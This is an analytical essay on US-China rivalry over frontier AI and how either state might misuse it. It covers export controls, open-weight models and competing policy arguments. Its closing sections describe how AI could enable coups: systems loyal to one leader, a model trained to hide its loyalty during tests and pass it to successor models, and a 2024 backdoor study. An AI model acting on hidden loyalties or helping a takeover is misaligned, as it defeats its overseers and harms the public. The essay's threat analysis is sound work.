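# US-China competition over AI and the risk that either state misuses frontier systems

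## The two rivals, their AI systems and what counts as state misuse

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Each government treats leadership in AI as a matter of national security and fears how the other might use it. American officials have argued since 2022 that China uses advanced computing to modernise its military and track its own citizens. Chen Yixin, the head of China's state security ministry, warned in September 2026 that "hostile forces" could use AI against the country's political system. He cited two American model families, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, as tools that make it easier to find and weaponise software flaws, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

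These fears centre on frontier systems, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Which models qualify can change within months. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fell from third in the world on one widely used index in July 2026 to ninth by September because American companies had released newer models.

### The developers and the states behind them

Private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, build the American frontier systems. The leading Chinese developers are also commercial companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). In *Full Stack* (2025), the research institute RAND credits private firms with most of the growth of Chinese AI. The Chinese state supports the industry with an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, a network that pools computing power across data centres, and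 its own laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Lab. RAND considers some of this support wasteful, particularly how scarce chips are allocated to companies.

In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House cyber official, guessed that a handful of American technology giants probably have more free cash than the Chinese Communist Party can currently marshal for AI. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, added that American laboratories are pursuing artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any mental task a person can do, while Chinese policymakers mostly want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. This difference offers limited reassurance about misuse, because a police force could watch a city with a good enough model in wide use, without general intelligence.

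Neither government owns its country's main AI developers, but the two have different powers over them. The US government relies largely on contracts, export licences and testing by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). China is a party-state, in which the Communist Party directs the state, the military and, when it chooses, private firms. China also pursues military-civil fusion, a policy of sharing technology between the civilian and military sectors. The organisations that could misuse a model are similar in both countries. China has the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Ministry of State Security for intelligence and the Ministry of Public Security for policing. The United States has its armed forces, intelligence services such as the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and thousands of local police forces.

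### The rivalry from 2017 to 2026

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan set targets for Chinese AI to keep pace with the advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and for China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It proposed using AI in courts, farming and hospitals, as well as in policing and military command. It also acknowledged that China lacked high-end chips.

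Five years later the US Commerce Department targeted that weakness. Frontier systems take enormous amounts of compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, equipment or computing access to another country. The seller must apply for a licence, which officials may refuse. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), released by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security on 7 October 2022, announced licence requirements for advanced computing chips, goods bound for Chinese supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned factories that made the more advanced kinds of processor and memory chip faced a "presumption of denial", and Americans needed a licence even to help such factories. Officials cited China's weapons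 programmes, military planning and human rights abuses as reasons for the controls.

Washington tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In the Brookings discussion, Chan judges that they slow Chinese laboratories now by depriving them of compute, but also give China a strong reason to build a complete chip industry of its own.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost less to use than comparable American ones, and stock markets around the world fell. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) recount in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that DeepSeek had relied on H800 chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with the earlier limits. R1 was also an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) so that anyone could run and alter it. Edelman compared a closed model to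 a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. The comparison slightly overstates how open such models are, since many developers who publish the parameters withhold their training data.

The important difference for misuse is that the developer of a closed model keeps control of it, and can watch for abuse and cut a user off. Once the parameters of an open-weight model are released, any government, including the American one, can run it on its own machines and remove its safeguards without telling anyone.

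Jin and colleagues connect the export controls with China's growing interest in open models. They counted how often programmers copied, or "forked", language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around major US policy announcements. Copies rose by 0.143 per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The timing fits the idea that restrictions pushed Chinese programmers toward models they could not lose access to, but it is weak evidence of cause because much else was happening in AI in the same weeks.

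The Trump administration set out its own programme on 23 July 2025 in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, declaring the country to be "in a race to achieve global dominance". The introduction, as reprinted in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), promises economic and military benefits to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem. Both guests on the Brookings podcast thought the word "race" too simple. Edelman suspected that American politicians often use the word to justify policies they already favour, but he found the idea more deeply built into politics and economics in China.

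Hacking became central to the argument after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company claimed that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Chan said it would be bad for the United States if China had a model of that level first and could test it on American defences. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which briefly ranked third in the world. People dispute how far behind Chinese developers are; the estimates Edelman had heard ranged from three to 18 months.

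Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026 and agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The rivalry continued, and on 16 November the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen three days later.

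### What state misuse means

State misuse is the deliberate use of AI by a government, or on its orders, to attack others unlawfully, repress people, or seize or entrench power beyond lawful limits. A government might attack another country by using AI to hack into its power grid. It might repress its own people by using AI to search their phone records for critics, then jailing those it finds. To seize or entrench power, a president might use AI systems that obey illegal orders to replace soldiers and officials who would refuse them, or spread large numbers of forged recordings of an opponent during an election.

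The words "unlawfully" and "lawful" leave open whose law counts. For attacks, the standard is international law, including the United Nations Charter and the laws of armed conflict. For hacking that falls short of armed force, the law of the country where the victim is located must also count. A government's own statutes cannot settle whether it represses people, because a legislature or ruling party can vote to permit repression. Human rights law provides a better test, which requires an intrusion to serve a legitimate purpose, such as stopping violent crime, and go no further than that purpose requires. The United States and China have both signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but only the United States has ratified it.

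Uses of AI to gain or keep power are harder to judge evenly. The legal limits on power are mostly domestic, such as elections, terms of office and independent courts, and China's constitution places few of them on the Communist Party. A Chinese leader could therefore entrench himself without breaking any law, while an American president who did the same would break several. Read literally, the definition of misuse would be stricter on the United States. Considering how a leader keeps power partly corrects this, because using AI to silence rivals is repression even if the country's constitution allows it.

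Several other dangers lie outside the definition. An accident is one. Edelman imagines a crisis in which an anti-aircraft system with some AI in it shoots down a plane and nobody can explain what happened. That could start a war, but no government ordered it. (A government that fields a system it knows to be unreliable comes close to the line.)

Crime by private users also falls outside the definition of state misuse. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) notes that both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs with AI. A gang's fraud becomes state misuse only when a government orders or hires the gang. The same reasoning applies to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers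 of illicitly distilling American models. Beijing rejected the charge. Even if the charge is true, it concerns companies copying a product, and calling it state misuse would require evidence that the party-state directed them.

The last exclusion from state misuse is lawful military use, which neither government proposes to give up. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two presidents had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation. Such an agreement implies that armies will use AI.

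### Three cases

Espionage is hard to fit into any definition of misuse, because international law has no general ban on it but nearly every country punishes it at home. A spy agency's use of a model to break into a foreign firm counts as misuse, because officials ordered the break-in and it is a crime in the firm's country. The same test covers American and Chinese operations alike, including many that spies on both sides would call routine, so the label alone is a poor guide to how serious an operation is. That depends largely on what the intruders do once inside. Reading a defence contractor's mail is less serious than stealing designs to give to a competitor, a practice that Xi and President Barack Obama each renounced in 2015. Planting code that could cut off a hospital's power is far worse than either.

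An army that uses a model to choose targets in a declared war is not necessarily misusing it. The declaration does little to settle whether the use is lawful, since the UN Charter forbids aggressive war whether or not it is declared. The use is lawful if the army is fighting in self-defence, aims at military targets and weighs the likely harm to civilians against the military gain. If commanders use the model to single out civilians or to carry out an unlawful invasion, that is misuse. If the model misidentifies a school as a barracks, the result is an accident, unless the commanders had stopped caring whether its target lists were right.

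Whether a police search of citizens' messages counts as misuse depends on whose messages the police search and why. Police who search one kidnapping suspect's phone under a judge's warrant are doing ordinary police work, whatever software they use to read the texts. Searching everyone's messages for criticism of the government is repression, even where a statute permits it. A scan of the whole population's messages for terrorist plots falls somewhere in between, because its purpose is legitimate but its reach is very hard to justify.

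AI matters in this case because a state no longer needs a huge staff of clerks to read everybody's mail. In its 2017 plan, China's State Council hoped that AI would "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain social stability. It also wanted AI for food safety and earthquake warnings, and the plan alone does not prove what the police later did. The same test for misuse applies to American agencies when they collect or buy citizens' data in bulk without a warrant.

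### Capability, intention and opportunity

The definition classifies acts after they have happened. To judge a threat in advance, an analyst has to estimate a state's capability, intention and opportunity. Capability is what its models, chips and specialists can do. Intention is what its leaders mean to do, now or once they are able. Opportunity is the opening they would need, such as an unpatched network abroad or domestic courts that no longer check the government's power. If any one of the three is absent, there is no threat.

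Capability, opportunity and intention do influence one another, however. Leaders who acquire a new capability may find uses for it that they had never considered. Chip controls act on capability, software repairs and judicial oversight act on opportunity, and talks can at best change what each side believes about the other's intentions. Outsiders can test a released model but not a leader's plans, so estimates of intention usually have the least evidence. Chan's worry about a Chinese model at the level of Mythos and Chen Yixin's warning about Claude and GPT are both based on capability and opportunity, with intention largely assumed.

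The three main views in the debate differ mostly over which factor deserves the most weight. People who see Chinese frontier AI as a distinct threat, one that comes from who holds the capability as well as from the capability itself, stress the party-state's intentions and the scarcity of checks on it. Those who warn that American frontier AI could also be misused focus first on capability, because the strongest models are American. They add that domestic checks can weaken and that a new administration can bring new intentions. A third group considers the race the greater danger, because the steps each state takes for its own safety alarm the other and help create the hostile intentions both fear.

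## The case that Chinese frontier AI is a distinct threat

People who call Chinese frontier AI a distinct threat need not think that Chinese models beat American ones, or that American officials are harmless. They compare what two governments could do with the same model. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI gives whoever controls it great power to coerce foreign states and people at home.
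2. The Chinese party-state can direct any Chinese firm, including those that build frontier systems.
3. No court, legislature or newspaper in China can stop the party's leaders from using those systems as they wish.
4. The leaders' stated aims conflict with other states' security and with people's rights inside China.
5. The same model is therefore more dangerous in the party's hands than in the hands of a government that others can restrain.

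Premise 1 concerns the technology and would apply to any owner. The claim that the threat is distinct depends on the other three.

### Remler's framework

Daniel Remler (2026) makes the case most fully in *Red Lines*. He led AI policy in the State Department's office for emerging technology before he joined CNAS, a Washington think tank. He accepts that any capable model without good safeguards is dangerous, whoever built it. But he thinks the most serious risks come from the political system around the Chinese models, because the Chinese Communist Party tolerates no independent centre of power and treats AI as a tool of statecraft.

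Remler sorts the risks into six kinds by combining three "domains", the kinds of power that AI adds to, with two "vectors", the routes by which the harm arrives. In the first vector, state instrumentalization, the party itself uses AI. In the second, proliferation and dependency, Chinese models spread abroad because they are cheap, open-weight and easy to adapt.

| Domain | State instrumentalization | Proliferation and dependency |
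|---|---|---|
| Kinetic: physical force or the threat of it | Military modernization: AI in weapons, command, intelligence analysis and cyberattacks | Proxy empowerment: hostile states and armed groups pick up Chinese models with weak safeguards |
| Cognitive: what people believe and perceive | Information control: surveillance, censorship and influence campaigns | Systemic presence: models in wide use offer openings for spies and carry the party's views |
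| Economic-technological: control over resources, technologies and markets | Industrial dominance: AI makes Chinese industry stronger and more self-sufficient | Economic leverage: foreign users come to depend on Chinese suppliers, whom Beijing can lean on |

The second, less familiar vector is dependence on Chinese models. If a ministry in a developing country downloads a free Chinese model, trains it further on national records, teaches its staff to use it and writes its purchasing rules around it, moving to another model could take years. Remler expects such dependence to give Beijing leverage. Even if the ministry runs the model on its own computers so that no data reaches China, he argues, the model still carries the party's views and is easier for hackers to hijack. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek models support him on both points. It is less clear how Beijing would gain leverage, because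 DeepSeek can stop publishing new versions but cannot switch off a copy the ministry already has.

Much of the table's right-hand column also falls outside state misuse, since Remler writes that the dependencies arise "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Widespread use of Chinese models gives the party-state an opportunity that someone would still have to exploit. Industrial dominance is not misuse, since every government wants productive factories.

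Remler also thinks American officials should judge the danger by what Chinese models can do, including whether they have crossed a threshold such as running a hacking campaign without human help. Officials tend to ask instead how many months the models trail American ones. A Chinese model that can run such a campaign threatens an American water company even if a better American model exists. He thinks focusing on the American lead makes officials complacent when it grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

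Remler is right about surveillance, because better American models do not protect a dissident whom the Chinese police track with an adequate one. His measure fits hacking and war less well, because the defenders also have AI. A Chinese model that finds a flaw in a power company's software is much less useful if an American model found it first and the company repaired it. Remler concedes that a wider gap would reduce some risks in some categories.

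His recommendations are modest given the threat he describes. Most of the six would help the US government learn more. For example, the Commerce Department would publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and Congress would give CAISI $10 million to $20 million a year for the work. He also favours tougher measures, including tighter export controls, but doubts that officials know enough yet to target them properly. He has no evident commercial stake in the issue, though his proposals would expand the kind of government work he used to do. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported the report.

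### The argument for a democratic lead

Remler writes mostly about existing models, but *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, is about superintelligence, which nobody has built. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, uses the term for AI much smarter than the smartest human scientists. He expects it to do decades of military research in a few years, and he compares the resulting advantage to the American-led coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition barely matched Iraq in troops and tanks, but its weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

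Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a state a lopsided military advantage, and might even let it destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. That would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for a state to impose its will on all rivals. A dictator who had it could also make his rule permanent. Robot soldiers and police would obey him without question, so he would not need to fear a coup or an uprising, and AI could examine every citizen for signs of dissent.

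He expected China to be a serious competitor because it builds power stations much faster than the United States and could steal secrets from poorly guarded American laboratories. He wanted the democracies to get about two years ahead. He argued that if the lead were only two months, American developers would race on without checking whether they could control their own systems, whereas a two-year lead would give them time to pause. Once the American lead was beyond doubt, Washington would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous weapons.

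Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), calling it an "entente strategy". Mateusz quotes its main elements in a critical essay for the research group Convergence Analysis. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI and use it to achieve military superiority. It would then share the technology's benefits with a widening group of countries that supported its plan to promote democracy. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy would damage American security.

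Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes four tools that could help a government seize or keep power: fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, personalised propaganda, and strategic advice from AI systems cleverer than any human adviser. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among possible abusers, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, by implication including his own. His first remedy is to stop selling China chips, chipmaking tools and data centres. He would also ban democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and require safeguards for autonomous weapons.

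Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want a lead, the measure that Remler distrusts, but they differ over what it is for. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China, which would leave Chinese citizens under the permanent dictatorship he describes. Amodei thinks a world divided into stable autocracies would be a disaster even if none of them conquered another. He wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which is close to what Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, has warned of.

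Each also stands to gain if people believe him. Lawfare, a national-security publication, noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on his thesis. A course page at Aalborg University later put the fund at more than $1.5 billion. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, so a ban on chip sales to China would slow its rivals. Anthropic also supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and fear of China makes its products easier to sell to the government. These interests are a good reason to check the premises one by one.

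### How much coercive power AI gives

Remler's argument requires only a weak form of the first premise, that AI adds to what police forces, hackers and armies can already do. Few people would dispute that, although Remler judges Chinese models too immature for wide military use. His example of AI in combat comes from the American side, where Claude reportedly helped choose targets in Iran in 2026. Aschenbrenner's argument requires a much stronger form of the premise, as does the part of Amodei's case that concerns conquest.

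Mateusz separates three claims that advocates of a race usually treat as one. It may be possible in principle to build AI that confers a decisive strategic advantage, but that doesn't establish that the United States could build it soon, or that trying would leave the country better off once China reacted. He adds that great superiority often fails to make others obey, citing the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq.

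Iraq offers evidence for both sides of this dispute. In 1991 better technology destroyed Iraq's army within days. After 2003 the same kind of superiority toppled its government but could not produce a stable and friendly one. Mateusz's examples are strong evidence against the idea that AI would let one state run the world, but weaker evidence against its use for coercion, because a state that wants its neighbour to give up an island, for example, needs only a credible threat.

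Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, doubts that either country could keep a decisive lead for long. Chinese laboratories have trailed American ones by months, and he notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, still fears that Chinese AI will spread the norms of a government that spies on its citizens, and he wants Washington to stop American companies from helping to build China's surveillance industry.

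Amodei replies that AI may differ from nuclear weapons because each generation of models can help design the next, so a small lead could grow. Nobody has yet shown that it would grow fast enough to stop a rival from catching up. He also argues that even if the great powers balance one another, each could still use its AI against its own population, which would have nothing comparable to defend itself with.

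### What the party can make a company do

The usual evidence for the second premise is the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Remler quotes its central requirement, that all organisations and citizens "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". This duty appears in Article 7, which qualifies it with "in accordance with law" and also requires everyone to keep secret whatever they learn of the work. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for help, and Article 8 requires them to respect human rights and the lawful interests of companies and individuals. Anyone who obstructs the agencies faces up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

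The law is broad, but it covers intelligence work and does not require anyone to design weapons for the PLA or train a model for the police. Other rules fill some of the gaps. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to cooperate with the security services. Rules from 2021 require them to report newly discovered software flaws to the government before telling the public, which gives Chinese intelligence early knowledge of weaknesses it could exploit. Measures from 2023 let the authorities examine the training data and parameters of generative AI models.

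American law can also force companies to hand over data in secret, but an American firm can contest the order before a judge who does not answer to the agency that issued it. A Chinese firm has no independent court to appeal to, as Remler points out, so the qualifications in Articles 7 and 8 protect it only as far as the party allows.

Chinese companies are sometimes slow to comply with the state. In 2019 Ant Group and Tencent withheld customers' loan data from a credit bureau backed by the central bank. Regulators halted Ant's share listing the following year, for reasons that went well beyond the data, and then made the company restructure. The episode suggests that a large firm can delay the state over a commercial matter but probably cannot defy it for long. Companies also evidently neglect some rules that officials do not press them to follow. Chinese regulations nominally require safeguards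 against biological misuse, yet Remler himself found no Chinese developer whose technical papers mention testing for it.

Neither case involved intelligence agencies or the military. A firm that refused an intelligence agency's request would break the law by revealing it, so the lack of public refusals is weak evidence either that firms always comply or that they sometimes refuse. Outsiders can say with some confidence that a Chinese developer would have little protection if senior leaders insisted that it cooperate.

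### Military-civil fusion in practice

Military-civil fusion is supposed to get Chinese companies to cooperate with the military without the state having to insist. China's leaders made the policy a national priority in 2017, and the State Council's AI plan that year called for research to flow both ways between the civilian and military sectors. Remler concedes that "practical friction" slows the process, but argues that no company has the legal basis or the political freedom to refuse.

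Military-civil fusion has had uneven results so far. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined PLA purchasing records for 2023 and 2024 and found that 70 percent of the suppliers that won AI contracts were newcomers to defence work that reported no state ownership. Fusion would produce such a figure, but so would ordinary competition for contracts, and American companies also sell AI to the Pentagon.

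After awarding a contract, the PLA still has to make the system work in the field. Remler lists as obstacles old software that does not connect to new models, commanders who do not trust the results, and battlefield jamming that cuts links to distant computers. Every army faces these problems, and Beijing cannot remove them by decree. He calls them matters of engineering and bureaucracy that the PLA can solve in time. That is plausible, but armies have sometimes taken decades to solve such problems.

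The companies also differ a good deal. Zhipu, now trading as Z.ai, earns much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises and has close links to the Chinese government. The US government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, yet within weeks of R1's release, more than 20 large state-owned companies had begun to integrate the model into their work, and the PLA also adopted it quickly.

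DeepSeek's case makes the second premise less important in practice. The Chinese army can download an open-weight model, Chinese or American, without ordering a company to hand it over. Control over a company matters more for obtaining what the army can't download, such as unreleased models, knowledge of a model's hidden weaknesses, and the time of the engineers who built it.

### What restrains the party

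The third premise has the best support of the four. China's courts, legislature and press all answer to the party. Developers must register public AI products with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and pass a broadly defined security assessment first. Users abroad have no say in any of this, and Amodei observes that Chinese citizens don't either.

China's government does face informal restraints. Local officials ignore orders, ministries fight over budgets, and leaders worry about unrest. The government abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, weeks after street protests, although the spread of the virus and the cost to the economy also contributed to the decision. Amodei argues that AI endangers these informal restraints in particular. An autocrat needs thousands of people to carry out his orders, and some of them will balk at the worst ones, but he would need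 far fewer people if software could read every message and identify every protester.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) draw a harsher conclusion from the same premise. They argue that the American legal system would hold American companies to an AI treaty, but nobody in China could hold the Communist Party to it, so Beijing would sign and then cheat. They accuse China of evading its commitments in trade agreements, and they cite Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. Those precedents show that governments without independent courts have cheated on treaties, but they don't establish that China "intends to cheat" on this one, which Dodge and Hochberg state as a fact.

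### What the party wants

The fourth premise combines two claims that need separate evidence. The claim about rights inside China is well supported. The state has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and has used AI in their surveillance. It also has a stated policy of using AI to limit what people may read and say, with regulations that require models to reflect "socialist core values" and to refuse content that subverts state power.

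The argument about other states is strongest for Taiwan. Beijing claims the island, has never ruled out taking it by force, and calls the dispute an internal matter, but Taiwan governs itself. Remler notes that the PLA would have to deter or defeat American forces to be sure of taking it. An unprovoked invasion planned with AI would be state misuse on a very large scale.

The evidence is weaker beyond Taiwan. Remler interprets the party's "core interests" (sovereignty, security and development) as unlimited in scope and incompatible with a US-led international order, though other readings are possible. Mateusz found in early 2025 that the party had not said whether it wanted a decisive advantage from AI and seemed mainly interested in specific applications. China's latest five-year plan has since put AI at the top of its list of frontier technologies. This shows that the party values AI highly,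 but it is little evidence of a wish to dominate other countries. An analyst who takes Chinese slogans literally would, to be consistent, also have to take the White House's talk of "global dominance" literally.

A government can also be brutal at home and cautious abroad. Much of the evidence that the argument's supporters cite, from censorship to the camps in Xinjiang, shows how the party treats people it already rules. It is weaker evidence of what the party would do to Japan or the United States. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the party's intentions. He relies instead on its record and on the stakes, because if he is right and the democracies lose, they may never recover. This argument supports caution under uncertainty, and it would apply to any secretive rival with the same capabilities.

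### A Chinese threat or a threat from unchecked power

Several of Remler's six risks would remain if the same models had a different owner. A model with weak safeguards helps terrorists wherever its developer is based, and he grants that users can strip the safeguards from American open-weight models too. Any important supplier has economic leverage, and the United States uses its control over advanced chips to slow China down. The risks that depend on the Chinese Communist Party are narrower: compulsory political slant, early access to software flaws, and surveillance that nobody can appeal.

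Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first because China "most combines AI prowess, an autocratic government, and a high-tech surveillance state". Russia would also fit that description if Russian companies built models near the frontier, and so would a democracy whose courts and elections had stopped working. The threat is distinct in that it depends on who holds the capability. Apart from China's claim to Taiwan, though, the argument describes a type of government, of which China is currently the most capable example.

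Remler would answer that this makes little difference today, because a government has to plan for the rivals it has. American developers publish far more about their models, submit to outside tests and work under the rule of law, while the party already controls Chinese developers. Amodei agrees about the order of priority, but he worries that AI tools need so few operators that an elected government could use them to get around its own safeguards. He thinks some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

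Aschenbrenner defends democracy because he is unsure what the right values are and wants power to stay with a system that can correct its mistakes. He says this is why he wants the United States to win, rather than because its values are better. He argues that superintelligence would let its holder crush all opposition, and he expects that "anyone" would struggle to resist the temptation.

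## The case that American frontier AI could be misused too

Aschenbrenner's remark that anyone would struggle to resist such power also applies to American leaders, whose country has the strongest frontier systems. The Chinese government focuses on the risk to other countries, arguing that Washington leads in AI, uses technology controls to stay ahead, and has a long record of spying and hacking abroad. Writers in democracies worry more about what could happen inside the United States. They argue that a constitution restrains a leader only while he needs many people to cooperate, and that AI could do those people's work.

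### What Beijing asserts and what it documents

In July 2026, after American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce called the threats "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). By September the ministry was accusing Washington of pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Amodei published an essay that month urging continued limits on chip sales, and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

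The best support for this charge comes from Americans. The export controls are public, and the White House has declared a race for "global dominance". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a US commission that in 2024 proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence. Washington plainly wants to lead, but "monopoly" is an exaggeration, since the same ministry boasts that some Chinese models are already among the world's best. Neither Washington's effort to stay ahead nor Beijing's effort to build up Chinese industry is state misuse.

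The ministry's own evidence is thin. It claimed that "many" American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named none of them.

The magazine Beijing Cultural Review made a more careful argument in its preface to a Chinese translation of Remler's report, which the website Huxiu carried under the title *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) (roughly, "US hawks' report makes a rare admission of losing on two fronts"). The magazine argues that Washington can use American computing, payment systems, satellite positioning and operating systems as a weapon because much of the world runs on them. Remler has a similar worry about dependence on Chinese models. The preface gives one example, the limits on Russia's use of some American software after the war in Ukraine began. These limits show that the leverage is real, but they are a poor example of misuse because Russia had invaded its neighbour.

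Chinese officials make a similar complaint about military power. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) reports that a government white paper of November 2025 added AI and cyberspace to China's arms-control agenda. In the white paper, the government warns of "hegemony, power politics, and unilateralism" (quoted in *The Chinese White Paper on Arms Control in the New Era*, University of Padova Human Rights Centre). It also accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority". UTS (2025), an Australian university, takes this to mean the United States, but the accusation concerns that country's growing arsenal and missile programmes, so it is not evidence about AI.

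In March 2026, Jiang Bin, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, said that China opposes using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military hegemony". Tencent News carried his answer in Chinese in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Military AI should stay under human direction and not run out of control"). He also warned that the film *The Terminator* could come true, which Dawn reported in *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*. He cited no particular American operation. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, noticed more PLA commentary on American wartime AI at about the same time, so the subject evidently interests Chinese officers as well as spokesmen.

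Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, made a narrower, more technical argument. He said that language models are still too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that American efforts to build them into military systems could set off an arms race, according to the Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. He worries mostly about error and escalation, which fall outside state misuse.

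China's strongest accusation is about hacking. In March 2026, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools to search China's power grids for weaknesses. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that the United States had attacked China's critical infrastructure and planted code in it "even before the development of AI". She also said the US government asks American technology companies to serve its military and political aims. Her reply, published by the ministry as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), gives no evidence for these claims.

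Documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked in 2013 showed that the agency collected data from American internet companies and had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms firm. The public evidence that Americans planted code in Chinese infrastructure is weaker. But the older record shows that American agencies secretly hack Chinese targets, so it is reasonable to expect them to use AI for the same work.

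### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

The argument that the US government could misuse AI starts from how coups fail. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) write in *AI-Enabled Coups* that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power." A leader needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, so they have some power to stop him by refusing to help.

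"AI-Enabled Coups" considers what would happen if AI surpassed the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, so its argument is partly a forecast. It identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to attempt a coup, even in established democracies. A president's coup would count as state misuse, but a company leader's would count only if officials were behind it.

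The simplest mechanism is an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems and insist that they put his orders first when orders conflict, perhaps arguing that a rival's army will move faster if American systems have to check whether orders are legal. If he later ordered the arrest of legislators, no officer would be left to refuse. The process could also begin in civilian offices, where loyal systems could track opponents and censor critics long before armed robots are deployed. A general strike would achieve little if software kept the offices running.

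In the second mechanism the loyalty is hidden. An insider, most plausibly at an AI company, trains a model to serve him but behave normally in tests. The company then uses that model to help build the next one, and the model passes the loyalty on. After several generations, the government buys what looks like an excellent and law-abiding system for its army. Since one model can run as thousands of copies, the insider needs to corrupt only a few systems. In 2024, Anthropic researchers demonstrated part of this by training a model to write sound code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, they planted a simple trigger, which is much easier than creating a loyalty that survives several generations of models.

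The third mechanism is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the strongest model to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, find legal loopholes, or hack the military's drones. This works even if the model has no special loyalty to them. Only a handful of companies build frontier systems, and a company or government can always cite security as a reason to restrict one. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it feared that the public would misuse the model. That was probably a sensible precaution, but outsiders would find it hard to tell such a precaution from the early stage of a takeover plot.

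The mechanisms also reinforce one another. For example, a company head with exclusive access to the best model could use it to build hidden loyalties into AI systems that weaker auditing tools would miss.

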